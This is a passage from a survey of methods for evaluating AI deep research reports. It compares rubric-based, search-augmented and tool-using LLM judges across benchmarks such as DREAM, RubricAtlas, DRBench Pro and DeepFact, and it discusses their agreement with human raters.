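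Gemini does all this without tools and is instructed to ignore factual accuracy. A second model, GPT-5-mini, checks the claims part by part. It searches the web for evidence on the report's main factual statements, whether or not they have citations, and labels each one right, wrong or unknown. Partly false statements count as wrong, and the report's factual score is the share of statements labelled right.

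The team tested nine commercial systems with reports from August to November 2025. The table shows their average scores, including quality scores from a second judge, GPT-5.

| System | Quality, Gemini as judge | Quality, GPT-5 as judge | Statements checked per report | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 5.29 | 87 | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.53 | 4.73 | 57 | 60.7% |
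| OpenAI | 7.28 | 4.63 | 46 | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.17 | 4.23 | 37 | 72.4% |
| Doubao | 7.06 | 4.46 | 81 | 69.5% |
| Grok 4 | 6.92 | 4.18 | 47 | 61.8% |
| Perplexity | 6.86 | 4.08 | 61 | 58.9% |
| Manus | 5.95 | 3.60 | 58 | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 2.72 | 25 | 76.4% |

The systems' quality and accuracy rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.08. Claude came second for quality but second to last for accuracy, while Manus came second to last for quality but first for accuracy.

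The quality ranking stayed the same in three runs with Gemini as the judge, and switching to GPT-5 only swapped Doubao and Qwen. But GPT-5 gave much lower scores, so quality scores, like precision figures, are comparable only when they come from the same judge. GPT-5 also used criteria that Gemini had written, so changing the judge would not reveal whether those criteria favor Gemini's own style of report.

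Wang and colleagues compared the fact checker's judgments with those of people, but published no comparable test for the insight or coverage scores. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the checker agreed with them on 73%. An expert with help from GPT-5.2 then re-examined 20 disagreements and sided with the checker in 70% of them. This suggests that the checker is more accurate than the 73% figure implies, though 20 cases are few and the expert had help from a model in the same family as the checker's.

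### DREAM: searching before writing the questions

In DREAM, by Ben Avraham and colleagues, an agent reads current sources on each research question and then writes two sets of checks. The first set contains yes-or-no questions about key information, and the second contains questions about reasoning, with a plan for testing the answer. For the bus report, a judge following such a plan might extract the fuel and electricity prices, find independent figures and see whether the claimed savings still follow. The agent writes the checks before it sees any report, so all reports on the same question are judged by the same checks.

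It then assigns each check to the simplest judge that can handle it. A model without tools scores the writing and answers the coverage questions, because the search for key facts is already done. An agent with tools tests the reasoning, and fixed procedures check facts and citations.

One test of DREAM compared current reports from December 2025 with reports that simulated earlier knowledge, on 20 fast-changing subjects such as TikTok's legal status in the United States. DREAM's coverage score fell from 79.4 for the current reports to 44.8 for a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and 22.3 for January 2024. RACE's comprehensiveness score was 50.0 for both the current and the January 2025 reports. RACE checked whether the TikTok report identified the relevant law, which an old report could do, while DREAM checked whether it gave the current deadline of 23 January 2026.

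A second test used two fluent reports on each of ten questions, one sound and one with deliberate reasoning flaws such as circular arguments. The flaws lowered DREAM's reasoning score by about 40% on average and RACE's score by about 9%. RACE scored several of the flawed reports higher than the sound ones.

Both results favour letting the judge search, but the samples are small and the experimenters chose faults that DREAM was designed to find. Human ratings of the coverage questions give some further support, with scores for verifiability rising from 0.75 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 when retrieval was used. Raters can tell whether a listed question is relevant and clear, but their ratings do not show whether the list omits something important.

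### RubricAtlas: what one reference report leaves out

A good expert report can supply scoring criteria, but another expert might have covered different topics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, measured how much this matters. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate. For each type, language models found questions that recurred across reports on different companies, then listed the results a good answer should deliver and yes-or-no checkpoints for each result. The collection has 921 questions and 8,160 checkpoints.

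One question is what gives an oil and gas producer an advantage over similar firms and whether that advantage can last. One required result is a comparison with other firms, and its checkpoints are whether the report names those firms and gives comparable figures. A comparison with the industry average sets the score for that result to zero.

A result's score is the share of its checkpoints that the report passes. RubricAtlas averages these scores for each question, then takes a weighted average across questions. Questions that most expert reports address have a weight of 10, and less common ones have 20 because the team considered them a sign of depth. Averaging in stages keeps a question with many checkpoints from dominating the total.

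The typical expert report covered only 54% of the questions for its type. To test how this affected evaluation, the team recalculated the ten research agents' scores using only the questions covered by the expert report from which each task came. The agents' reports and the judge's verdicts stayed the same. Scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and the new ranking of the agents had a Kendall's τ of 0.60 with the original. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about nine of the 45 pairs of agents switched order.

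Part of this change came from having fewer questions, since random question sets of the same size gave a τ of 0.81. The choice of report still seems to matter, because single reports drawn at random changed the leading agent in 24% of trials, compared with 7% for the random question sets. With ten reports per type, coverage reached 96% and τ was 0.95. All these comparisons used the full collection as the standard, so they show how unstable a single reference is but don't establish which questions a reader needs answered.

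RubricAtlas also tests how well a checklist responds to content. Deleting the passages that answered a question lowered its score from 0.64 to 0.21 on average. Adding 40% irrelevant text produced no detectable increase, though the test could have missed a change of up to about 3 points. The team did not test on-topic padding, which is harder for a judge to recognize.

The judge has no web access and checks only whether an analysis is present. A report could use invented figures and still pass the checkpoints for comparing oil producers.

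### DRBench Pro: criteria from a knowledge graph

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces expert reports with links between Wikipedia articles. It starts from a root article and follows links for up to three steps, with Claude Opus 4.8 selecting the relevant ones. From the Suez Canal, for example, one branch might lead to the Suez Crisis and then to the United Nations force that followed it. Each test case combines ten main branches. Claude writes a research question that fits them and, for each link, one criterion for judging whether the report covers the relationship between the two subjects. The agent under test sees only the question.

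The benchmark has 144 cases and 44,102 criteria, about 306 per case. A judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, but only "satisfied" earns credit. The method then calculates two scores. Breadth (B) measures how well a report covers the ten main directions, and depth (D) measures how far it follows chains of related subjects, with less credit for a distant link when an earlier one is missing. The combined score is

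S = √(B · D).

A report that scores 0.5 for both breadth and depth gets 0.5 overall. One that scores 0.8 for breadth and 0.2 for depth gets only 0.4, although its ordinary average is also 0.5.

Keeping the structure brought the scores closer to expert opinion. Three experts rated 72 reports, and their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the combined score and 0.60 with a simple count of satisfied criteria. The experts' ratings therefore depended on more than the number of facts.

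The model that builds the benchmark may also affect the result. When the team rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points. This could be because a Claude model favours the subjects another Claude model would choose, or because of chance in such a small sample.

DRBench Pro measures coverage of a field better than it measures relevance to a particular request. A Wikipedia link shows that two subjects are related, but a reader may have no use for the connection. The best agent's combined score was 57%, and some of the missing 43 points may reflect sensible decisions about what to leave out.

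### What a tool can and cannot decide

The criteria in these systems fall into three kinds, depending on how much outside evidence can help the judge score them. The examples below concern the bus report.

| Kind of criterion | Examples | What remains for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A tool can settle it | The report has at most 5,000 words. The savings add up. The grant deadline is correct. | Very little, if the source is reliable |
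| A tool can inform it | The report covers the main obstacles. The towns it compares are similar. The recommendation fits the evidence. | Deciding which obstacles matter, how similar is similar enough and how strong the evidence is |
| It stays a matter of judgment | The explanation suits a council member. The emphasis is right. The report is pleasant to read. | Nearly everything |

Coverage mostly belongs in the second row. A search can find out what went wrong when other towns bought electric buses, but a person or model has to decide which of those problems the report must mention. Checking the report against that list is then easy. Relevance is similar, because a tool can find out what a passage refers to but not whether this reader needs it.

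A report's depth depends partly on its reasoning, which DREAM tests with tools, and partly on whether it explains enough. Code can check a report's headings and length, but deciding whether its order helps the reader takes judgment. Usefulness depends most on who is asking. DeepResearchEval creates its tasks from detailed personas, but its scoring prompt contains only the task, so the judge may lack information about what that person already understands.

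Judges agree much less as criteria become more open. In RubricAtlas, two judge models gave the same verdict on 85% of checkpoints, with a Cohen's κ of 0.71 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). When the same models looked for flaws in arguments, the median κ across ten types of flaw was only 0.16. Even for calculation errors, many of which code could settle, κ was 0.29. *Autorubric* reports a smaller gap on ResearcherBench, where judges disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis and about 15% of those about listing or detail.

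Rewriting a criterion can move it to a different row. "Makes a meaningful comparison" calls for judgment, but a judge can easily check "names two towns of similar size and gives their costs per kilometre". The new wording can be scored more reliably, but it is narrower, since a report could meet it with two badly chosen towns.

### How much of quality a list can hold

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a single overall score hides the reasons behind it and lets superficial features influence the judge. Separate criteria show where a report falls short and are harder to distort. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* gives good evidence of this. Without set criteria, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, and two other Claude models passed 83% and 75% of them. With the six handwritten checks, the judges caught every flaw.

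Good criteria can also cover aspects of quality that a list of facts would miss. The oil and gas question in RubricAtlas asks for comparisons and for conditions under which an advantage might disappear, which superficial reports tend to omit.

The opposing view is that some qualities belong to the report as a whole. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that a fixed list of criteria cannot anticipate every way a work may be good, and that adding up scores does not show how its parts work together. The argument is strongest for creative writing, the paper's subject, but *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, suggests that weighing arguments and persuading a reader may also be hard to score with criteria fixed in advance. For the bus question, the best report might show in two pages that the council should first find out whether the local grid can supply the depot.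 A rubric with 40 criteria about costs, range and grants would give that report a low score.

Long reports have an advantage under such rubrics. In RubricAtlas, a report twice as long as another on the same task scored about 6 points higher with one judge and 4 with the other. The longer reports may have contained more analysis, and irrelevant padding did not raise scores. But the score does not account for the reader's time, so a point that few readers need can still raise it.

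The case for rubrics is convincing for judging coverage and spotting missing analyses, but much weaker for judging soundness, emphasis and usefulness. Developers can reduce the risk by asking a panel of experts which criteria are essential, a method that *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) traces to work on educational and psychological tests. They should also ask the panel which criteria are missing, since voting on a list cannot reveal omissions. *SoK* proposes testing rubrics combined with either a limited overall score that the judge must justify or a direct comparison of two answers. In the bus example, either addition could allow the judge to credit the two-page report for an insight missing from the rubric.

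## Accuracy compared with judges without tools

A tool-using judge usually has more evidence, a longer prompt, more steps and more computing time than an ordinary LLM judge, and any of these could make it more accurate. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, by Arduin Findeis and colleagues, partly separates these effects by testing the same language models with and without tools, and by trying more than one prompt for the judges without tools.

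### One judge with and without tools

The system adds tools to an existing LLM judge and handles a pair of answers in four steps:

1. A language model answers questions about each text, such as whether it might benefit from running code. The replies determine which tools to run.
2. The chosen tools examine each answer. The fact checker works like SAFE and by default makes up to three searches per fact. The code tool runs programs and can write extra tests for them, and the maths tool uses code to check calculations.
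3. A language model reads the question, both answers and the tools' findings, then picks the better answer.
4. If no tool suits either answer, the ordinary judge decides instead. If tools suit only one of the two, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

To test the fact checker, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) answer each of 100 questions twice, including one about what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. They then changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair, so the unchanged answer was the correct choice. These "long-form" answers are only a paragraph or two, because the researchers asked for five or eight sentences.

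The programming test has 310 competition problems, each with a correct solution and a faulty one by GPT-4. The mathematics test, RewardMATH, has 483 problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. In the table, the simple prompt only asks which text is better. The ArenaHard prompt gives longer instructions and has the judge write its own answer before comparing the other two.

| Test | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
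|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o (May 2024), simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Programming | GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023), simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Programming | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 88% | 93% |

On the factual answers, tools raised the accuracy of the judge with the simple prompt by 18 percentage points. Switching to the ArenaHard prompt without tools raised it by 15 points, and adding tools then raised it by only two more. With 100 pairs, that last gain is a difference of two pairs, which is too few to show that tools helped the judge with the ArenaHard prompt.

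The 81% and 80% are also nearly the same measurement, because the team reused the verdicts from the tool steps for every ordinary judge, and the system fell back on the ordinary judge for only 2.2% of the factual pairs. The ArenaHard prompt therefore barely affected the verdicts with tools. A judge that first wrote its own answer and then checked the facts might do better than either method alone.

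An additional experiment came close to testing this combination by giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter directly, with each of the two prompts but without the four steps above. Without those steps, the tools did not noticeably improve GPT-4o's accuracy on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in the required format, especially on the factual pairs.

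Writing an answer first presumably helps because the judge recalls the facts before it reads another answer. This works for the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which appears many times in any large model's training data, but it would not work for a company's latest quarterly results. The test may therefore understate how much search would help on less familiar subjects.

### Where tools helped and where they did harm

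The programming results look like the strongest case for tools partly because the judges without tools did unusually badly, choosing the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. They preferred GPT-4's faulty programs, perhaps because GPT models tend to favour text that resembles their own. Running the code gave the judge strong enough evidence to outweigh this preference. The 34-point gain over the ArenaHard judge therefore comes partly from correcting a bias that another set of pairs might not have triggered.

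In mathematics, the results depended on the test. Tools brought both GPT-4o judges to about 93% on RewardMATH. The team also collected 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and paired each wrong answer with the correct one. Judges with tools reached only about 56% on these pairs, and the ArenaHard judge without tools beat them all. The pairs are hard for any GPT-4o judge because the wrong answers are GPT-4o's own.

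Tools did the most harm on simple programming tasks. On one such set, HumanEval, GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97% without tools, and adding tools lowered agreement by up to nine points. The researchers suspect that running code introduced noise. With so few errors to correct, tools also had much more room to lower the score than to raise it.

On 1,554 RewardBench pairs about chat and safety, areas the tools were not meant for, the losses in accuracy were under two points. The system fell back on the ordinary judge for 74% of these pairs. The team examined 30 errors in which the system had used tools and found that it had picked the wrong tool in nine. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two answers to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, although the label favoured the answer that refused. The ordinary judge was also wrong in 18 of the 30 cases.

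Given these results, it is worth improving the prompt before building a tool system, because trying a new prompt takes almost no effort. Tools are most promising where the ordinary judge is still weak and an outside check can settle the question.

### Different judges on the same benchmarks

Published comparisons more often compare one developer's tool-using judge with another developer's judge without tools. You et al. collected such scores for three benchmarks of paired answers. The table shows four judges with tools and three without. Agentic Reward Model adds correctness checks to an ordinary reward model, and VerifiAgent combines an assessment of the reasoning with tool-based checks. RRM, RM-R1 and Think-RM reason in writing before they decide. The table gives the year of each judge, except for VerifiAgent, where it gives the year of the model that ran it.

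| Judge | Year | Tools | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-8B | 2025 | Yes | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | 2025 | Yes | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| VerifiAgent with Qwen3-8B | 2025 | Yes | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis-7B | 2023 | Yes | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| Think-RM-7B | 2025 | No | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| RRM-7B | 2025 | No | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
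| RM-R1-Distill-7B | 2025 | No | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |

TIR-Judge leads on the first two benchmarks, and RM-R1 leads on JudgeBench by one point. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, so that point is about six pairs and could easily be chance. TIR-Judge's lead of almost ten points on RM-Bench is much too large to be chance. But the other judges with tools all score below the three without tools on RM-Bench, so tools don't guarantee accuracy.

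TIR-Judge runs code, which should help with mathematics, but it outscored RM-R1 in mathematics on RM-Bench and not on JudgeBench. TIR-Judge scored 91.9% to RM-R1's 83.9% on RM-Bench, and 71.8% to RM-R1's 82.1% on JudgeBench.

Themis scored close to 50% on all three, compared with an average of 93.3% on the data its developers built. Findeis and colleagues got similar results on their own tests, between 48.0% and 49.5%. They warn that their setup may have been at fault, and Themis's code tool also expects test cases that ordinary answer pairs do not include. Still, since two teams got results near chance, it is doubtful that Themis works well on unfamiliar kinds of data.

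The table's scores for TIR-Judge, Think-RM, RRM and RM-R1 come from published comparisons. Where results for other systems were missing, the survey reproduced them with released code. The judges also differ in their base models and training data. TIR-Judge started from Qwen3-8B, so part of its lead could come from a better starting model. Xu and colleagues report that, in the most favourable cases, TIR-Judge beat strong reasoning judges by 7.7% when comparing two answers and by 6.4% when scoring them separately.

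These benchmarks also give a judge little reason to look anything up. You and colleagues point out that the benchmarks do not isolate what tools or evidence contribute. The answers are short too, averaging 446 tokens in JudgeBench by Chen and colleagues' count and fewer in RewardBench. A high score shows that a judge can choose well between short answers, which is a different skill from finding a wrong date in a report.

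### Switching off only the search

A cleaner method is to remove only search from a finished judge. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with VERA, a judge of the reasoning that language models write while solving programming tasks. VERA searches the web to verify selected technical claims, such as what a library function does, and then scores the reasoning. A second step lowers the score if the reasoning ignored an ambiguity in the task.

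The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a correct piece of reasoning gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. All three judges in the table ran on GPT-4o-mini (July 2024). The plain judge gave each piece of reasoning an overall score.

| Programming task | Samples | Plain judge | VERA without search | VERA with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions (CoderEval) | 230 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
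| Fixing real software (SWE-bench) | 111 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Summarizing code (ClassEval) | 139 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Detecting bugs (DebugBench) | 252 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Search improved the scores on all four tasks, by 0.08 on average. The better instructions and the ambiguity step had already added 0.09 over the plain judge. The gain on SWE-bench is the largest but the least certain, because only 21 of the 111 SWE-bench samples contained correct reasoning. Without SWE-bench, search adds about 0.06 on average.

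This is good evidence that search can help a weak judge with technical claims. It also agrees with Findeis and colleagues' finding that much of a tool-using judge's lead over one without tools can come from the design of its prompts and steps. However, the samples consisted of reasoning about code, so the gain may be larger or smaller for reports.

Another way to compare judges is to fix the error rate and count how many cases each can decide. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied this idea to short factual answers. Its judge first gives a verdict from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web and judges again. If it is still too uncertain, it declines to decide.

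The researchers set the two thresholds using cases with known answers. Suppose a tester will accept errors in at most 20% of verdicts. With one pair of thresholds, the judge decides 200 of the known cases and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 15%. The true error rate could be higher, so the method calculates an upper limit for it with 95% confidence. The limit here is about 19.8%, so these thresholds pass. The method then uses the passing pair that lets the judge decide the most cases.

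Badshah and colleagues tested Qwen3 (April 2025) judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (July 2024) judge. At the same target error rate, a judge that could search when unsure decided substantially more cases than one restricted to a single mode. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the largest Qwen3 judge decided about 45% of cases from memory when the error rate was limited to 20%.

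The 95% guarantee is exact only for thresholds chosen in advance. Trying many pairs of thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this. The method assumes that future cases resemble the known ones, so a judge tuned on trivia could make far more errors on the claims in a medical report.

### Judges of long outputs

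The tests so far used short texts. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure judges on much longer ones, but neither includes a tool-using judge.

LongJudgeBench, by Chen and colleagues, combines six datasets: two of deep research reports, and one each of scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Experts supplied or checked the reference labels. For one of the deep research datasets, the team had four models write reports on 40 tasks using four styles of prompt, then paid experts about $2,260 to assess the resulting 640 reports. These reports keep their tables, figures and layout, which many other datasets discard.

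Eight judge configurations each ran under four conditions: with no help, with a rubric, with reference material such as a known answer or an expert's report, and with both. Qwen3-Max with references had the highest average accuracy, at 67.4%. Only 12 of the 32 combinations scored above 60%. Some averages fell below 50%, partly because judges had to match ties exactly and because refusals and texts too long for the model counted as errors.

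References resemble what a successful search would return, although they are not tools. The table lists the dataset in which the judge decides whether a final answer is correct separately from the research reports, surveys and medical reviews. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published scores, excluding creative writing, which had no suitable references.

| Judge | Year | Final answers, no help | Final answers, with reference | Reports and reviews, no help | Reports and reviews, with reference |
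|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 40.2% | 79.8% | 36.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 2025 | 49.7% | 78.8% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 2025 | 45.9% | 73.4% | 47.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 53.2% | 82.9% | 58.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 70.9% | 82.3% | 39.8% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 59.8% | 89.2% | 59.8% | 62.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 61.7% | 82.3% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
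| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | 57.9% | 84.8% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| Average | | 54.9% | 81.7% | 52.2% | 54.1% |

Giving judges a reference raised their average accuracy by 27 points on final answers, but by only two on reports and reviews. A judge can check a final answer against a known one, but an expert's report on the same subject doesn't establish which of two other reports is better, for the same reasons that coverage and depth are hard to look up. If search results work like references, tools will help a judge far more with the facts in a report than with its overall quality.

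More reasoning did not make up for missing information either. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B was less accurate at judging final answers and reports, but more accurate on one of the research collections and on creative writing. Among judges without tools, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate on final answers but close to the least accurate on reports. Swapping the order of two medical reviews made it reverse its choice 55.6% of the time.

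A search might have prevented one of the judging errors in the benchmark. A user asked how Streamable HTTP, a communication method that Anthropic had recently released, worked. The response spent most of its 14,000 tokens on a different streaming feature. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the response 8.85, while the experts gave it 5.37. Chen and colleagues leave judges with retrieval to future work.

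The results by length above suggest that length alone does not explain the low scores, but some judges in the benchmark ran out of context space when given long texts together with references and a rubric. Retrieved pages would take up more of that space, so a tool-using judge of long reports needs to store short extracts or examine one section at a time.

Long-form RewardBench tested more than 20 reward models and LLM judges on general questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematics. The best three were Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B (2025), a small scalar model, with 74.9%, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) with 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) with 74.4%. Most items offer four answers, so guessing would score about 32%, and these scores cannot be compared directly with results from tests that compare two answers.

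The labels make this benchmark unsuitable for testing fact-checking tools. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer by scoring the answers against criteria it had written, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choice. If both models overlooked a false claim in that answer, a tool-using judge that found the claim and chose another answer would lose a point. Chen and colleagues criticize the benchmark for this circularity.

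The mathematics labels come from known solutions, so they do not have this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) scored 90.2% on mathematics by reasoning in writing, while most scalar models scored around 70%. A tool-using judge has to beat a judge that reasons this way to show that its tools are worthwhile.

The closest thing to a comparison for whole research reports is the two small experiments with DREAM described above. Criteria based on a search exposed outdated facts and bad reasoning better than criteria written without one. Because the experimenters chose those faults themselves, the experiments cannot show how often search would change the verdict on an ordinary pair of reports.

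### Whether better models need tools less

The experiments above that compared the same judge with and without tools used models from 2023 to 2025. Several results suggest that tools help less as models improve. In Findeis and colleagues' factual test, the difference was largest for the simpler judges, including one based on GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the tests of OpenReward, search helped GPT-4o more than it helped Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) or DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025). In Wu and colleagues' experiment, constant searching clearly helped three weaker models but barely helped GPT-5.5 (2026).

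Search can make a strong model less accurate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models to estimate quantities such as health and personality statistics, with and without web search. With search, the typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. It fell from 5.5 to 2.6 for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), the weakest of the four in this setting, but that improvement could have been due to chance. The experiment was preliminary, with 25 questions per dataset and the models set to low reasoning effort. It also tested estimating numbers, which is a different task from checking claims.

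A simple calculation shows how both effects can arise. Let k be the share of cases that a judge can decide from memory. Suppose search improves accuracy by g on the other cases but lowers it by h on the familiar ones, because some results are misleading. The overall gain from always searching is

gain = (1 − k) · g − k · h.

If searching raises accuracy by 30 points on cases a judge doesn't know (g = 0.30) and lowers it by five points on cases it does (h = 0.05), a judge that knows half the cases gains 12.5 points overall by searching on every case. A judge that knows 80% gains two points, and one that knows 90% loses 1.5. If the last judge searched only on the cases it didn't know, it would gain three points. As models learn more, the decision about when to search matters more, and the average benefit of searching is a worse guide to what a selective judge could achieve.

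Some facts will be missing from a judge's memory however good the model is, and in tests by Kumar and colleagues, more expensive judges did not make up for a missing source. Deep research reports contain many such facts because agents write them from recent or specialized pages. Search will therefore probably remain useful longest for checking the facts in these reports, provided the judge can find and understand the right pages.

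### What a fair test needs

To measure what tools contribute, a tester should keep the language model and the final judging prompt the same and change only the access to evidence. The prompt without tools needs as much work as the prompt with them, because if the tester tries ten versions of one and only one of the other, the comparison will partly reflect the extra effort spent on one prompt.

Computing time also has to match. A judge that checks 40 claims may write 50 times as much text as one that reads the answers and picks a winner. The ordinary judge could use the same budget to check each claim from memory, write its own answer first, or judge the pair several times and take a vote. A useful experiment would run the same model under four conditions:

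- a single judgment without tools
- a judgment without tools that uses the same budget as the tool-using judge
- the full tool procedure with irrelevant search results
- the full tool procedure with real search results

The difference in accuracy between a judge given real search results and one given irrelevant results shows what the evidence contributes. The difference between a judge given irrelevant results and one without tools shows what extra thinking contributes. If the judge is as accurate with irrelevant results as with real ones, any gain comes from the procedure, and the tester can skip the search.

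The responses should be long enough to raise the problems that tools are supposed to solve. The error-insertion test in Long-form RewardBench is a good starting point, and a tester could extend it to full reports and add errors about recent events and obscure details. Inserted errors are probably easier to check than natural ones, so the test also needs reports in which experts have found mistakes. A separate set of pairs of responses that differ only in depth or organization would show whether fact-checking distracts the judge from other qualities.

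Testers should report results for familiar and unfamiliar facts separately. They can sort the facts by first asking the model each question several times without tools. A frozen collection of documents is safer than the live web for the main comparison, because a live search might return a page containing the benchmark's answers.

A test comparing two judges needs enough pairs to detect a difference in their accuracy. Suppose exactly one of the judges is right on 20% of the pairs, and the better judge is five percentage points more accurate overall. A tester would need about 625 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. With 100 pairs, as in Findeis and colleagues' factual test, the difference would have to be about 12 points. Long reports also often share a topic or come from the same system, which makes the pairs less independent and raises the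 number needed.

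## Comparison with human raters

Human raters make mistakes, so whether a judge agrees with them doesn't establish whether it is right. Comparing the two therefore requires measuring both how often their verdicts match and which is right when they differ. The second is harder to measure because someone has to settle the disputes. Researchers either bring in a referee with more time and better evidence, or plant errors in the text so that they know the right answer from the start.

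### Non-expert raters

In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers on about 16,000 facts from biographies written by language models. The workers had already labelled these facts for the FActScore project. SAFE gave the same label as the workers 72% of the time. The researchers then picked 100 of the disagreements at random and judged them themselves, with full use of the internet. They agreed with SAFE on 76 and with the workers on 19.

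If SAFE and the workers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be right on about 93% of all facts and the workers on about 77%. Both figures are probably too high, because SAFE and the workers can make the same mistake. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the workers, who checked the biographies against Wikipedia while SAFE searched the whole web. The people who built SAFE also served as the referees.

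Experts did little better against the fact checker in DeepResearchEval, since the referee agreed with the fact checker in most of the disputes described earlier. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact checker's more exhaustive checking.

When errors are planted in one of two answers, the better answer is known without human judgment. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, three non-expert annotators compared the 100 pairs of factual answers in which one answer had one to three altered details. On average, they called a tie 18% of the time. When they chose an answer, they picked the unaltered one in 76.83% of cases.

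An annotator who calls a tie has not identified the worse answer, so the annotators' accuracy depends on how ties are counted. They were right about 63% of the time if ties count as failures, and 72% if each tie counts as half a success, the average result of a coin toss. The second figure is the fairer comparison for a judge that always chooses between the two answers.

The best judges with tools scored about 81%, but the ArenaHard judge scored 78% without them, so a judge doesn't need tools to match these annotators. With only 100 pairs, a score near 80% could be off by about eight points in either direction.

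People can easily miss such errors. In one pair, both answers are fluent and full of dates, but the first gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys and the second gives it eight. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue affect people but not their system. They also cite earlier work in which an assertive tone changed how many errors people noticed.

### Specialists in their own fields

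Non-experts are a low standard for research reports, so Huang and colleagues tested specialists for *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in their area. The team preferred students because professors in its pilot tests often paid less attention to fine detail. There were probably five experts, since each checked three reports and the test set has 15.

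The conditions favoured the experts. Each wrote six research questions in their own specialty, and three deep research systems wrote two reports each in response. From each system's two reports, the expert chose the one they felt most confident about checking. The experts knew that the material contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full payment.

The experts labelled about 40 sentences per report, 621 in total. Of these, 143 were hidden checks with known answers. The team planned one supported sentence for every four unsupported ones, but the final checks had 23 supported and 120 unsupported, or about one to five. For the supported ones, the team chose narrow statements, such as a single statistic, and confirmed that the cited source backed them.

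For the unsupported ones, it altered real sentences to imitate three kinds of mistake that it had seen in research reports:

- **Collecting sources:** One report credited a study by Guo et al. with a finding about how antibiotic resistance spreads, and a study by Forsberg et al. with a finding about less mobile genes. The altered sentence swapped the two studies.
- **Analysing them:** "About one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one in every 300.
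- **Generalizing from them:** In the Duolingo sentence discussed earlier, one factor among several became the main one.

Working without help, the experts correctly labelled 87 of the 143 hidden sentences (60.8%), although they reported high confidence in their answers.

### Audit-then-score

Given this result, Huang and colleagues stopped treating the experts' first labels as final. Their procedure, called *audit-then-score*, can revise the labels each time someone tests a new checker:

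1. Experts label every claim and give their reasons. This is the first version of the benchmark.
2. A new checker, the challenger, labels the same claims and gives its evidence.
3. Wherever its label differs from the current one, it submits a challenge.
4. An auditor compares the reasons for the two labels and accepts the challenge only if the new ones are stronger.
5. The accepted changes produce the next version of the benchmark.
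6. The challenger is scored against that version.

In symbols,

B_{t+1} = B_t ⊕ ΔB_t.

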